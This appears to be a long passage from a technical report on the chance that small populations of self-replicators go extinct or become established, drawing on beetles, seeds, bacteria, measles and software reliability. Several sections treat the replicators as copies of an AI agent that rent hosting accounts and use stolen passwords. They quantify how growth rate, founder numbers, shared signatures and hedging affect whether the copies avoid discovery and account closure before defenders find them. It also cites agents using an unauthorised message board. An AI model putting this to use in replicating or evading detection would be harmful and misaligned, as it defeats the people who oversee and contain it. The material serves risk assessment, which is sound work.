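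The kind of variation that matters in one experiment may not matter in the next. Dallas, Melbourne and colleagues (2021), in *Initial abundance and stochasticity influence competitive outcome in communities*, set up 768 flour beetle populations of one or two species and counted them after a generation. When the species that Melbourne and Hastings had modelled lived alone, the best model included environmental variation but no lasting differences between individuals. For a closely related species, the reverse was true. Dallas and colleagues suspected that small differences in the yeast content of the flour, or in the position of the boxes in the incubator, had caused the environmental variation. Even tightly controlled conditions may therefore differ enough between populations to affect the result.

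### How to tell the sources apart

The most reliable method is to follow individuals for several periods. The variance in offspring numbers among individuals in the same period measures individual luck. Changes in the average between periods reflect both shared conditions and individual luck, because each average comes from a limited number of individuals, so an analyst has to subtract the part due to luck.

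Suppose researchers track 25 individuals a year, the variance among them is 1.5, and the variance of the yearly averages is 0.10. Individual luck accounts for 1.5/25 = 0.06 of that 0.10, and shared conditions account for the remaining 0.04.

If only population counts are available, the analyst can compare how much the growth rate varies at different population sizes. When the two sources are independent, the variance of the growth rate is

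Vₑ + V₁/N.

If the variance in growth rate is 0.19 with about ten individuals and 0.055 with about 100, then V₁, the variance from individual luck, is 1.5 and Vₑ, the variance from conditions that change for everyone, is 0.04. The beetle models use the same principle.

Melbourne says this method typically needs counts from at least 20 points in time. Crowding can change the growth rate, so the analyst has to allow for it before attributing the remaining variation to luck or conditions. If observers' counts are typically off by the same percentage at every population size, the errors look like environmental variation. Counts from several places at the same time can help, since a season that affects them all will move their growth rates together.

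The last step is to estimate the expected value of ln(m), which decides whether extinction is certain. *Estimation Problems in Branching Processes with Random Environments* (Dion and Esty, 1979) provides estimators and confidence intervals for both this quantity and the ordinary mean, but the intervals can be very wide. In the example with means of 3 and 0.3, the expected logarithm is −0.053, but the value for each generation differs from it by 1.15. After 20 generations, the standard error is still about 0.26, so the data are compatible with both steady growth and steady decline. Reducing the standard error to half the distance between the true value and zero would take about 1,900 generations.

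## How to correct for identical copies that fail together

Two insects of one species usually differ a little in their genes, but two copies of an AI agent may have the same weights and instructions. They may also rent machines from the same hosting provider and use the same stolen password to get into computers. They often leave the same signature, a pattern in files or network traffic that defenders can search for. If the password stops working or the provider closes their account, all the copies can disappear on the same day. The rule qⁿ assumes that copies fail independently, so in that case it gives far too low a chance that they all fail.

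Engineers call this common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can cancel the benefit of spare components, and they trace the first guidance on modelling it to a 1975 study of reactor safety. For software, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) distinguish the shared cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism, which exposes several components to that cause, in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. If a provider closes an account, the closure is the cause and the copies' reliance on that account is the coupling, so copies on other accounts would survive even if their weights were identical.

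### An event that removes every copy

Let c be the chance that some event removes all the copies before they establish, and let q be the chance that one founder's line dies out if no such event happens. The introduction fails if the event happens, or if it doesn't and all n lines die out anyway. The chance of failure is therefore

c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With q = 0.5, ten independent founders all fail in about one in 1,000 introductions. If c is 0.3, all ten fail about 30 per cent of the time, and a thousand founders would do almost no better. If c is 0.04, a 95 per cent chance of establishment takes seven founders, compared with five if they were independent. If c is 0.05 or more, no number of founders can give a 95 per cent chance.

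The beta-factor method in reliability engineering uses the same idea. It attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a shared cause and treats the rest as independent. Suppose each of ten components fails with probability 0.01. If their failures are independent, all ten fail with probability 10⁻²⁰. If 1 per cent of each component's failures have a shared cause, the probability rises to about 10⁻⁴, almost all of it from that cause.

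The failure rate of single founders already includes the common event. In the example with c = 0.3, a single founder fails 65 per cent of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), so β is 0.3/0.65, or 0.46. Someone who knew only that rate and assumed independence would expect all ten founders to fail 1.3 per cent of the time, when the actual rate is 30 per cent.

Engineers estimate β from records of past failures or from checklists of what the components have in common. Someone assessing AI agents has little such data and has to judge c for each shared feature.

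Splitting the founders helps if the event can reach only part of them. Suppose five founders use one hosting provider and five use another, and each provider independently has a 30 per cent chance of closing its accounts. Each group fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.32, so both fail about 10 per cent of the time. But if all ten depend on one stolen password, splitting them does not change the risk that it stops working.

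### An R0 that is unknown but the same for every copy

Identical copies in similar places have the same R0, but the assessor may not know what it is. Averaging q over the possible values of R0 and then treating the founders as independent is wrong, because it lets some founders have a high R0 while others have a low one. Suppose there is an even chance that R0 is at most one, so that q = 1, or that R0 is 2 with geometric offspring, so that q = 0.5. The average q is 0.75, and raising that to the tenth power wrongly gives a 6 per cent chance that ten founders all fail.

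As with conditions that change for everyone, the assessor has to average qⁿ over the possibilities:

½ × 1¹⁰ + ½ × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

As the number of founders, n, grows, the chance of failure approaches the probability that R0 is one or less. With more than a few founders, the estimate depends mainly on how sure the assessor is that R0 exceeds one.

Uncertainty about q greatly raises the number of founders needed, even if q has no definite chance of being exactly 1. If every value of q from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that all n founders fail is the average of qⁿ, which is 1/(n + 1). A single founder fails half the time, as it would if q were known to be 0.5, but a 95 per cent chance of establishment takes 19 founders instead of five.

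The two corrections can apply together. If there is also a 30 per cent chance of an event that removes every copy, ten founders with the uncertain R0 above fail with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50, or about 65 per cent.

### One discovery that exposes all the copies

A shared signature creates a risk that grows with the population. When defenders find one copy, they learn what to search for and may be able to find the rest. Let d be the rate at which they discover each copy, and suppose that the population grows smoothly from N₀ at rate r, so that it has N₀exp(rt) members at time t. The rate of a first discovery at that moment is d times the number of copies. Adding this up until the population reaches N gives d(N − N₀)/r, so the chance that nobody has yet found any copy is

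exp(−d(N − N₀)/r).

The quantity (N − N₀)/r is the number of copy-days so far, where a copy-day is one copy running for one day. The table uses five founders, a population that doubles every three days (r = 0.231 per day), and d = 0.001 per day.

| Population | Day reached | Copy-days so far | Chance that no copy has been found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 195 | 82% |
| 100 | 13 | 411 | 66% |
| 200 | 16 | 844 | 43% |
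| 500 | 20 | 2,142 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 23 | 4,306 | 1% |

Each copy would escape notice for almost three years on average, but defenders would probably find one of them within about 16 days. A faster-growing population is more likely to reach a given size undiscovered, because it accumulates fewer copy-days of exposure along the way. If the population doubled every day, it would have a 75 per cent chance of reaching 200 copies undiscovered.

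Extra founders make early discovery more likely. With 50 founders instead of five, the chance of staying hidden for the first ten days falls from 82 to 14 per cent.

The formula leaves out luck in individual births and deaths, but this matters little here. If copies reproduce and disappear at constant rates, with an R0 of 2 and the same average growth, an exact calculation gives five founders about a 42 per cent chance of reaching 200 copies before extinction or discovery. Trapman and Bootsma (2008) studied the same problem for epidemics in *A useful relationship between epidemiology and queueing theory* and showed that when health workers detect each infectious person at a constant rate, the number infectious at the first detection follows a geometric distribution. *Splitting trees stopped when the first clock rings and Vervaat's transformation* (2011) uses a more general model that includes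 the possibility that a line dies out before anyone notices it.

If every discovery leads to the removal of all the copies, the formula implies that no growing population can last, because its chance of remaining hidden falls towards zero. If only one discovery in ten does, d is effectively 0.0001, and a growing population has a 92 per cent chance of avoiding such a discovery before it reaches 200 copies and a 65 per cent chance before it reaches 1,000.

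### Separately written programs that fail on the same inputs

Copies can fail together even when their code differs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the hope that a computer would rarely be wrong if it ran several separately written programs and took the majority answer. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same anti-missile task without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on a million more.

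Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, so being written for the same task may be enough to make programs fail together.

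Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper had warned that the result might not extend to other programs, but the result held when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, giving the same specification to AI coding agents. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more of these programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected.

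Using different agents gave little protection against shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both sometimes failed, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. Many had made the same geometrical mistake about circles. Voting still helped because the failures were not completely shared. A majority vote of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 for a single program.

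Experiments can seldom rule out rare shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that tests can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. The same difficulty applies to founders. To show with 95 per cent confidence that groups of ten founders fail no more than once in 1,000 introductions, someone would have to observe about 3,000 introductions without a failure.

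### Correlated errors among language models

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time; random choices would have matched 33 per cent of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

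Mixing models from different families reduces the overlap in their errors only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' internal activity to identify which false claims they accepted as true. With one method of reading that activity, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

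A correlation between pairs isn't enough to calculate the chance that many founders all fail. If two founders each fail with probability q and their failures have correlation ρ, both fail with probability q² + ρq(1 − q). For ten founders, the chance that all fail also depends on what causes the correlation. In the last three rows of the table, q is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3.

| What the founders share | Chance that one fails | Chance that two both fail | Chance that ten all fail |
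|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| A 23% risk of an event that removes them all (otherwise each fails 35% of the time) | 50% | 33% | 23% |
| Good or bad conditions, equally likely (each fails 23% or 77% of the time) | 50% | 33% | 4% |
| A 23% chance of an advantage that saves them all (otherwise each fails 65% of the time) | 50% | 33% | 1% |

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and shows that it matters in practice. All 67 language models tested got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.3 per cent. Chen attributes the excess to a cause that affects all the language models at once, which corresponds to c in the formula for a common event.

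Summaries based on pairwise correlations can therefore mislead. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models acting as judges were worth about two independent ones. It used the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten founders with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 2.7 effective founders. Using 2.7 as n in qⁿ gives a 15 per cent chance of failure for each of the table's three correlated cases, but the true figures range from 1 to 23 per cent.

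The chance that every model fails can be small even when their errors are very similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, yet all 15 models failed on only 1.6 per cent of questions. For founders, one success may be enough, so the relevant figure is the chance that all of them fail. None of these studies measured the survival of copies, and their percentages can't be used directly as values of c.

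### Do copies diverge enough to fail separately?

One could reply that copies stop being identical once they start running, because they arrive on different machines, receive different information and keep different notes. A similar dispute took place in computer security, though there the hosts were the ones running identical software. In 2003, the security consultant Daniel Geer and several colleagues warned in a paper that the dominance of Microsoft's products was a security risk. Udell (2003), in *Monoculture on the Potomac*, agreed with them but found the paper "strangely unsatisfactory".

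Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later qualified its argument in *Software Monoculture* (2010). He noted that the Storm worm had infected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Computers with the same operating system had different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates, so an attack that worked on one often failed on another. By the same reasoning, a defence that removes one copy of a replicator may miss an identical copy elsewhere.

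Schneier also thought that two systems are little better than one, and can even be worse, because an attacker needs to find a weakness in only one of them. But a replicator benefits from having two groups because only one needs to survive, which is why splitting the founders between two providers cut the risk from 30 to 10 per cent.

If the common event can miss some copies, the chance of failure no longer has a fixed minimum. Suppose that the event happens with probability c and removes each founder with probability h, independently of the others. A founder then fails with probability h + (1 − h)q when the event happens, and all n fail with probability

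c(h + (1 − h)q)ⁿ + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With c = 0.3, q = 0.5 and a 10 per cent chance that the event spares any given founder, ten founders fail 18 per cent of the time and 50 fail about 2 per cent of the time. If the chance of being spared is only 1 per cent, ten founders fail 29 per cent of the time and 50 fail 23 per cent of the time. An assessor therefore needs to know what fraction of founders the event would spare, as well as how likely the event is.

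Context can change how a model behaves. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models a harmful task either as a direct request or as unfinished work inherited from another agent. On the four systems that could take over the work in its original form, models carried out the harmful action 5 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the task than when they were asked directly. Two copies with the same weights but different histories may therefore respond differently to the same obstacle.

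But small differences in instructions may not be enough to stop copies from failing together. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much reliability improved when five generated programs voted on the answer. Groups of programs from a single model achieved 24 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups from several models achieved 44 per cent. Varying the prompt barely mattered: groups that used the same prompt achieved 42 per cent, and groups that used different prompts achieved 44 per cent. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, so copies may be especially likely to fail together when they meet an unusual obstacle.

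Agents with separate tasks can also end up doing the same thing. Wu and colleagues describe reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used the same unauthorised message board. Hidden communication, shared inputs or independent discovery could each explain this. If copies read one another's notes on such a board, their contexts become more alike.

Divergence helps mainly against failures caused by the copies' own decisions. A copy with different notes still stops running when its provider closes the account, and a signature in the weights that all the copies share can still be detected.

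### When a shared strength makes copies succeed together

Copies that share weaknesses also share strengths, so they all succeed together, as well as all fail together, more often than independent copies would. In Kohli's study, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and all nine were right on 290. Given each model's accuracy, independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong and about a tenth as many that all nine got right.

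Shared risk doesn't change the average number of lines that survive. Ten founders that each fail half the time leave an average of five surviving lines in every row of the table above. With a 23 per cent risk of an event that removes them all, at least one line survives in 77 per cent of introductions, and those introductions average 6.5 surviving lines. Introductions therefore establish less often than they would with independent founders, but those that do establish have more surviving lines on average.

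Even a strong common cause of failure can therefore leave a high risk of establishment. In the earlier example with ten founders and a c of 0.3, it lowers the chance of establishment from 99.9 per cent to 70 per cent. If all the copies share the ability to overcome the main obstacle, a single founder may be enough.

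## How replicators reduce their own risk of chance extinction

Many organisms reproduce more slowly than they could and are less likely to die out as a result. Bet-hedging means accepting lower average reproduction in exchange for less variation in it. In *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) count a strategy as bet-hedging only if it lowers the ordinary average of reproduction and raises the geometric mean, which is the long-run growth factor per generation.

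### Dormant seeds and the price of safety

Suppose each seed of an annual plant leaves four seeds in a good period and none in a bad one, and the two kinds of period are equally likely. The average is two, but the first bad period ends the line. If half the seeds stay dormant in the soil each time, the population grows by a factor of 2.5 in good periods (½ × 4 + ½ × 1) and halves in bad ones. The average growth factor falls to 1.5, but the long-run factor per period rises to √(2.5 × 0.5), or about 1.12, so the line can last.

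*Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (Cohen, 1966) calculates the fraction of seeds that should germinate for the fastest long-run growth. The table applies the same reasoning to this example. Its last column ignores individual luck.

| Share of seeds that germinate | Growth in good and bad periods | Average | Long-run factor | Chance that ten seeds ever shrink to one or none |
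|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 or 0 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Half | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.12 | About 40% |
| A third | 2 or 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.15 | About 8% |
| A fifth | 1.6 or 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.13 | Less than 1% |

Germinating a third of the seeds gives the fastest long-run growth, but germinating a fifth is much safer and only slightly slower. A plant whose seeds never germinated would die out, however, because seeds in the soil eventually die (Rees 1994). If 20 per cent of the dormant seeds died in each period, even the best germination fraction, now 37.5 per cent, would give a long-run growth factor of exactly one, and extinction would again be certain.

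In simulations, Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis found the same trade-off between fast growth and safety (*Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, 2026). Each newborn individual became one of two types at random. The fast type multiplied at a rate of 1 in good conditions and died at a rate of 1 in bad ones, while the slow type multiplied at 0.2 and died at 0.1. Growth was fastest when about 80 per cent of newborns were the fast type, but extinction was rarest when almost none were.

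When the share could evolve, populations capped at 100 settled between the two values. Larger populations evolved towards the value that gives the fastest growth, because a bad period has to last longer to wipe out a large population. Populations that have stayed small for many generations may therefore be better at avoiding extinction than populations that have long been large.

### Luck within a generation and between generations

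Dormancy protects against bad periods that affect every plant. A replicator can also reduce the differences in luck between copies alive at the same time (within-generation variance). Shpak and Proulx (2007) expect selection for this kind of hedging to be stronger in small populations, because individual luck averages out in large ones.

The geneticist John Gillespie proposed a simple correction in 1974. For a type competing in a population of N individuals, with mean offspring number μ and within-generation variance σ², the effective mean is

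μ − σ²/N.

For example, a steady type might have a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 1, and an erratic type a mean of 1.08 and a variance of 3. In a population of 20, their effective means are 1.00 and 0.93, so selection favours the steady type. In a population of 1,000, they are 1.049 and 1.077, so selection favours the erratic type. The effective means are equal in a population of about 67.

If a type's average growth factor is near one, variation between generations lowers its long-run growth factor below that average by about half the variance, at any population size. For example, if the growth factor averages 1.08 and good and bad periods give it a variance of 0.1, the long-run factor is about 1.03, whether the type has 20 members or 20 million.

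Steady reproduction is particularly useful to founders. The approximation for means just above one gives a single founder of the steady type about a 10 per cent chance of establishing, compared with about 5 per cent for one of the erratic type.

Xue and Leibler (2017), in *Bet-hedging against Demographic Fluctuations*, showed that this advantage can make a mixture of types worthwhile even if conditions never change. In their model, individuals live in patches that hold up to 100 each, and a few occasionally move to empty patches. One type has a birth rate of 2 and a death rate of 1. The other has rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so it grows at less than half the speed, but a single founder's line dies out only 20 per cent of the time instead of 50. (Its lifetime average is in fact higher, at five offspring instead of two. What it gives up is speed.)

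If individuals rarely move, most patches are full and the species' spread is limited by how often its founders succeed, which favours the slow type. If individuals move constantly, the species behaves like one large population, which favours the fast type. At intermediate rates of movement, a species does best by producing both types. An assessor who measures only how fast an established population grows could therefore underestimate how well its founders do elsewhere.

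### Safer copies, different copies and different places

Conservative hedging makes every copy safer. Suppose a hardier plant leaves 1.8 seeds in good periods and 0.7 in bad ones, with no dormancy. Its average is only 1.25, but its long-run factor is 1.12, the same as for the less hardy plant with half its seeds dormant. Dormancy is diversified hedging, in which copies differ so that the same conditions don't ruin them all.

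Haaland and colleagues report that in earlier models with two kinds of conditions, a generalist never did better than a suitable mix of specialists. Their own model allows for both kinds of hedging when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other. For example, a bird may raise weaker young if it breeds too late but lose them all if it breeds too early. If the best date varies unpredictably from year to year, a lineage can gain from breeding somewhat late on average and from varying its dates.

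A population can also survive because its members live in different places, which the ecologist P. J. den Boer called the spreading of risk. He compared two species of ground beetle over 19 years. The subpopulations of one species grew and shrank separately, while those of the other grew and shrank together, which gives much less protection.

In the seed example, spreading can reduce the risk without lowering the average. If all the seeds germinate and half land in each of two places with independent weather, the average is still two, but the chance of losing everything in one period falls from one in two to one in four. With ten places, it is about one in 1,000. By the strict definition, this is bet-hedging only if spreading lowers the average, for example because some seeds land in the sea. Spreading also helps when half the seeds stay dormant. If the population divides itself evenly between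 the two places before each period, its long-run factor rises from 1.12 to 1.30.

Villa Martín and Muñoz (2018), in *Bet-hedging strategies in expanding populations*, modelled populations spreading into unknown environments and found that hedging could help them, although it never helped a well-mixed population in the same model. When conditions changed slowly, variation from place to place favoured hedging more than variation over time did. When conditions changed very often, hedging brought no benefit, presumably because good and bad conditions averaged out before the bad ones could do much harm.

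### Evidence from desert plants and bacteria

The best-known field evidence comes from desert annuals in Arizona. According to the Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks*, 21 years of records show that reproduction depends much more on rainfall in some species than in others. The species with the most variable success germinate the smallest fraction of their seeds, as Cohen's reasoning implies they should. This is good support for the theory, though other differences between the species, such as how long their seeds survive in the soil, might also explain the pattern.

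Some bacteria have a similar defence. In a fast-growing population of *Escherichia coli*, about one cell in a million is a persister, a cell that has stopped growing and can survive an antibiotic that kills the rest. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that persister cells don't pass this state on. A population regrown from one persister contains the same small share of persisters as the original, so persisters are not resistant mutants.

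A form this rare gives a small introduction almost no protection. A colony of 1,000 cells has only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a persister, and a colony needs about three million cells for that chance to reach 95 per cent. Diversified hedging protects a handful of founders only if each form is common enough to be present among them.

Beaumont and colleagues (2009) saw hedging evolve in the laboratory. Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, describe how they grew 12 lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in alternating still and shaken broth. Every three days, they spread samples on plates, discarded every colony that looked like that round's founder, and chose a single colony with a new appearance to found the next round. A line could therefore continue only if it produced colonies that looked different from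 the founder, much as a bacterium in a host may survive only if the immune system doesn't recognise it.

In the ninth round, after about four weeks, two of the 12 lines contained bacteria that switched at random between two forms. In one form, most cells had a thick capsule. The researchers found nine mutations in one of these lines, one for each change of appearance. The last mutation caused the switching, even when they put it into the original strain. But its spread depended on the earlier mutations, which had left its immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain.

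Rainey and colleagues think two features of the experiment helped switching bacteria succeed. Discarding the common form favoured new forms, and restarting from a single colony removed the numerical advantage of faster-growing bacteria. They call the evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Later simulations by Libby and Rainey supported this explanation by showing that switching bacteria could spread from low numbers even when switching slowed their growth.

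### Why selection can remove a safer strategy

Hedging helps only when bad conditions arrive, and by then the hedgers may have died out. In the seed example, plants without dormancy multiply 1.6 times as fast as half-dormant plants in every good period. If the two start in equal numbers and ten good periods follow, the plants without dormancy outnumber the others by about 110 to one. In a place with room for 100 plants, chance could easily remove the last half-dormant plant, and the next bad period would then wipe out the population.

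Libby and Ratcliff (2019), in *Shortsighted Evolution Constrains the Efficacy of Long-Term Bet Hedging*, simulated microbes that switch between two forms. Each time step had a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that removed every microbe of one form. On their own, populations that switched in at least 10 per cent of births almost always survived 100,000 steps, while those that switched in 2.5 per cent or fewer always died out.

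The result reversed when fast and slow switchers shared a limited space and disasters tended to strike the same form repeatedly. The fast switchers kept producing the vulnerable form and lost more members, so the slow switchers replaced them. When a disaster eventually struck the other form, a population of slow switchers might have no members of the form that could survive it. Dividing the microbes among several subpopulations, with some movement between them, lowered the risk of extinction from disasters.

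A replicator that has survived a long calm period may therefore have lost whatever protected its ancestors.

### How to tell hedging from a response to warning signs

Copies may also differ because they respond to different conditions, which biologists call plasticity. *Aberrant clones* notes that plasticity can evolve only where cues are dependable. If seeds could forecast the weather perfectly, all would germinate before good periods and none before bad ones. The growth factors would be 4 in good periods and 1 in bad ones, with an average of 2.5 and a long-run factor of 2, far better than any mixture in the table.

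When a cue is sometimes wrong, the best strategy combines following it with hedging. If the forecast is right nine times in ten, about 87 per cent of the seeds should germinate after a favourable forecast and none after an unfavourable one, which gives a long-run growth factor of about 1.61. If every seed germinated after a favourable forecast, the line would die out the first time such a forecast was wrong.

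The first test is to put genetically identical individuals in the same conditions with the same cues. If they still differ, plasticity is an unlikely explanation, but the variation may be an accident of development. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* argues that researchers often label any variation as hedging without checking that it lowers average reproduction and makes the lineage's success less variable.

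An individual's caution can also look like hedging. Haaland and colleagues give the example of small birds that store extra fat when winter temperatures are unpredictable. The fat slows their escape from predators but raises each bird's own average chance of survival, so storing it is ordinary insurance rather than hedging.

Few studies satisfy all the requirements. The biologist Andrew Simons ranked the evidence for bet-hedging in six levels, from describing a trait that might be a form of hedging to showing that the amount of variation matches what theory predicts for the environment. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, a study of fruit flies that differ in their attraction to light, claims evidence at only the first three levels. Some results are negative. Annual killifish live in pools that dry up unpredictably,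 but the variation in their developmental rates was not linked to how unpredictable their environment was.

### Agents that can plan

Hedging evolves through repeated losses over many generations. An agent that foresaw the risk could in principle choose a safer strategy before the first loss, as investors do when they diversify a portfolio. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* draws this parallel. Such foresight could give a handful of founders protection that natural selection would take far longer to produce.

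Whether a planning agent would hedge depends on its goal. An agent that wanted the largest expected number of copies would not hedge in the seed example, because after ten periods the strategy without dormancy gives an expected 1,024 seeds per founder, compared with about 58 if half stay dormant. The 1,024 figure comes entirely from the one chance in 1,024 that every period is good. Only an agent that cared more about avoiding extinction than about the expected total would choose dormancy.

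The agent's forecast also has to be roughly right. Suppose it believes that one period in ten is bad, when half are. The best germination rate under that belief is 87 per cent, but under the true conditions this rate gives a long-run growth factor of about 0.69, so the line dies out. Identical copies may also share the wrong forecast and make the same choice, which would undo much of the benefit.

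Slower growth also gives defenders more time to make a discovery that exposes every copy. A population that grows 40 per cent as fast accumulates 2.5 times as many copy-days before it reaches a given size.

The 2026 evidence on deliberate hedging is indirect. The individuals simulated by Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues inherited their strategies and couldn't plan. The AgentWorm and *Share-Borne AI Virus* experiments didn't test whether an agent would accept fewer copies on average to reduce the chance of losing them all, so neither shows how much to lower an extinction probability to account for hedging. An assessor can still estimate the probability twice, once with the measured offspring distribution and once with a plausible hedged one, and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

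## How to judge whether an established population will last

A replicator that escapes early fade-out can still disappear later, because a large wave uses up the hosts it needs. Measles is the best-documented example. One infection gives lifelong immunity, so the virus depends on a steady supply of people who have never had it, mostly young children.

With an R0 of 20, each case infects fewer than one other person on average once fewer than 5 per cent of people are susceptible. The number of infected people is at its peak at that point, and the infections they go on to cause push the susceptible share well below 5 per cent. Cases then stay low until births have restored the supply of susceptible people.

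The average number of people infected at one time is roughly the number of new susceptibles per day multiplied by the duration of an infection in days. A city of 300,000 with 20 births per 1,000 people a year gains about 6,000 susceptible children annually, and without vaccination almost all of them eventually catch measles. An infection lasts about 13 days, so on average about 210 people are infected at once. If a trough reduces that number to a fiftieth, about four remain. Even if each case then infects one other person on average, with the number infected following a Poisson distribution, there is a 29 per cent chance that all four lines of infection die out within five generations, or about two months.

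The critical community size is the host population above which an infection persists without being reintroduced.

### Measles in cities and on islands

Maurice Bartlett estimated the critical population size for measles in papers of 1957 and 1960. Black (1966), in *Measles Endemicity in Insular Populations*, reports that Bartlett's mathematics implied that measles needs at least about 2,500 cases a year to persist. Bartlett counted three or more weeks without a new reported case as a fade-out. In the records of English and American cities, measles faded out wherever there were fewer than 4,000 to 5,000 cases a year, which corresponds to a population of 250,000 to 300,000.

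Black notes that about 30 new susceptible people a year would be enough to sustain the infection if cases occurred one at a time and at even intervals. The actual requirement is more than 100 times larger because cases come in waves.

Travellers can bring measles back to a city before anyone notices that it has died out, so Black studied islands. He compared monthly reports from 19 island communities for 1949 to 1964. The table lists ten of these communities.

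| Island community | Population | New susceptible children per year | Estimated share of cases reported | Months with measles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 550,000 | 16,700 | 24% | 100% |
| Fiji | 346,000 | 13,400 | 8% | 64% |
| Iceland | 160,000 | 4,490 | 45% | 61% |
| Samoa | 118,000 | 4,440 | 9% | 28% |
| French Polynesia | 75,000 | 2,690 | 27% | 8% |
| Guam | 63,000 | 2,200 | 11% | 80% |
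| Bermuda | 41,000 | 1,130 | 10% | 51% |
| Faroe Islands | 34,000 | 744 | 24% | 32% |
| Niue | 4,700 | 225 | 21% | 5% |
| Falkland Islands | 2,500 | 43 | Unknown | 0% |

Only Hawaii had no break in measles cases. Guam and Bermuda had measles far more often than their size would suggest, which Black attributes to their large, changing military populations and frequent flights. Measles can therefore be present most of the time in a place where it can't persist without being reintroduced. Hawaii had even more travel than Guam, so infected arrivals may have hidden fade-outs there too.

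Poor reporting can make measles seem to have died out when it is still spreading. If ten people catch measles in a month and each case has an 8 per cent chance of being reported, as in Fiji, there is a 43 per cent chance that no cases are reported that month. Mauritius gained more susceptible children each year than Hawaii and still had gaps in its reported cases, but these gaps are weak evidence of fade-out because it reported less than 1 per cent of its cases.

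Population density also mattered. Among seven communities with similar numbers of new susceptible children, epidemics lasted longer where people lived further apart. Black estimated that an epidemic in the most crowded conditions would end in about four months. He concluded that measles might fade out in a closely settled community of 350,000 or even 500,000, but might persist in a scattered one of little more than 200,000. Bjørnstad, Finkenstädt and Grenfell, in *Dynamics of Measles Epidemics*, put the critical size in Britain before mass vaccination at 300,000 to 500,000.

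### Births, school terms and the depth of the trough

More births should help an infection persist, but they also change the timing of its epidemics. Conlan and Grenfell (2007), in *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*, simulated populations of 10,000 to 3 million with different birth rates. Transmission rose and fell over the year, as it did in Britain with school terms and holidays. Occasional infected arrivals restarted the epidemics after each fade-out.

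At a birth rate of 20 per 1,000 people a year, roughly that of England and Wales, large measles epidemics came every two years. Raising the rate towards 30 made measles less persistent, because the extra children mostly enlarged the major epidemic of each two-year cycle and deepened the trough after it. The critical community size doubled between 15 and 30 births per 1,000. Above about 30, epidemics became annual, the troughs were much shallower and the critical size dropped sharply. Conlan and Grenfell say in one passage that high birth rates could halve the critical size and in another that doubling the birth rate cuts it to a fifth, so the direction of the change is clearer than its amount.

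Vaccinating newborns reduces the supply of susceptibles much as a lower birth rate would. In England and Wales, moderate vaccination left the critical size about the same, because epidemics became less frequent but the troughs were about as deep as before. Outbreaks in different cities also fell out of step, so an infected city was more likely to reseed one where measles had died out. Simulations suggest that in a country with a high birth rate, an R0 of about 20 and strongly seasonal transmission, incomplete vaccination could instead turn shallow annual cycles into deep two-year ones and greatly raise the critical size. Predicting this requires knowing how much transmission varies over the year, as well as the average R0.

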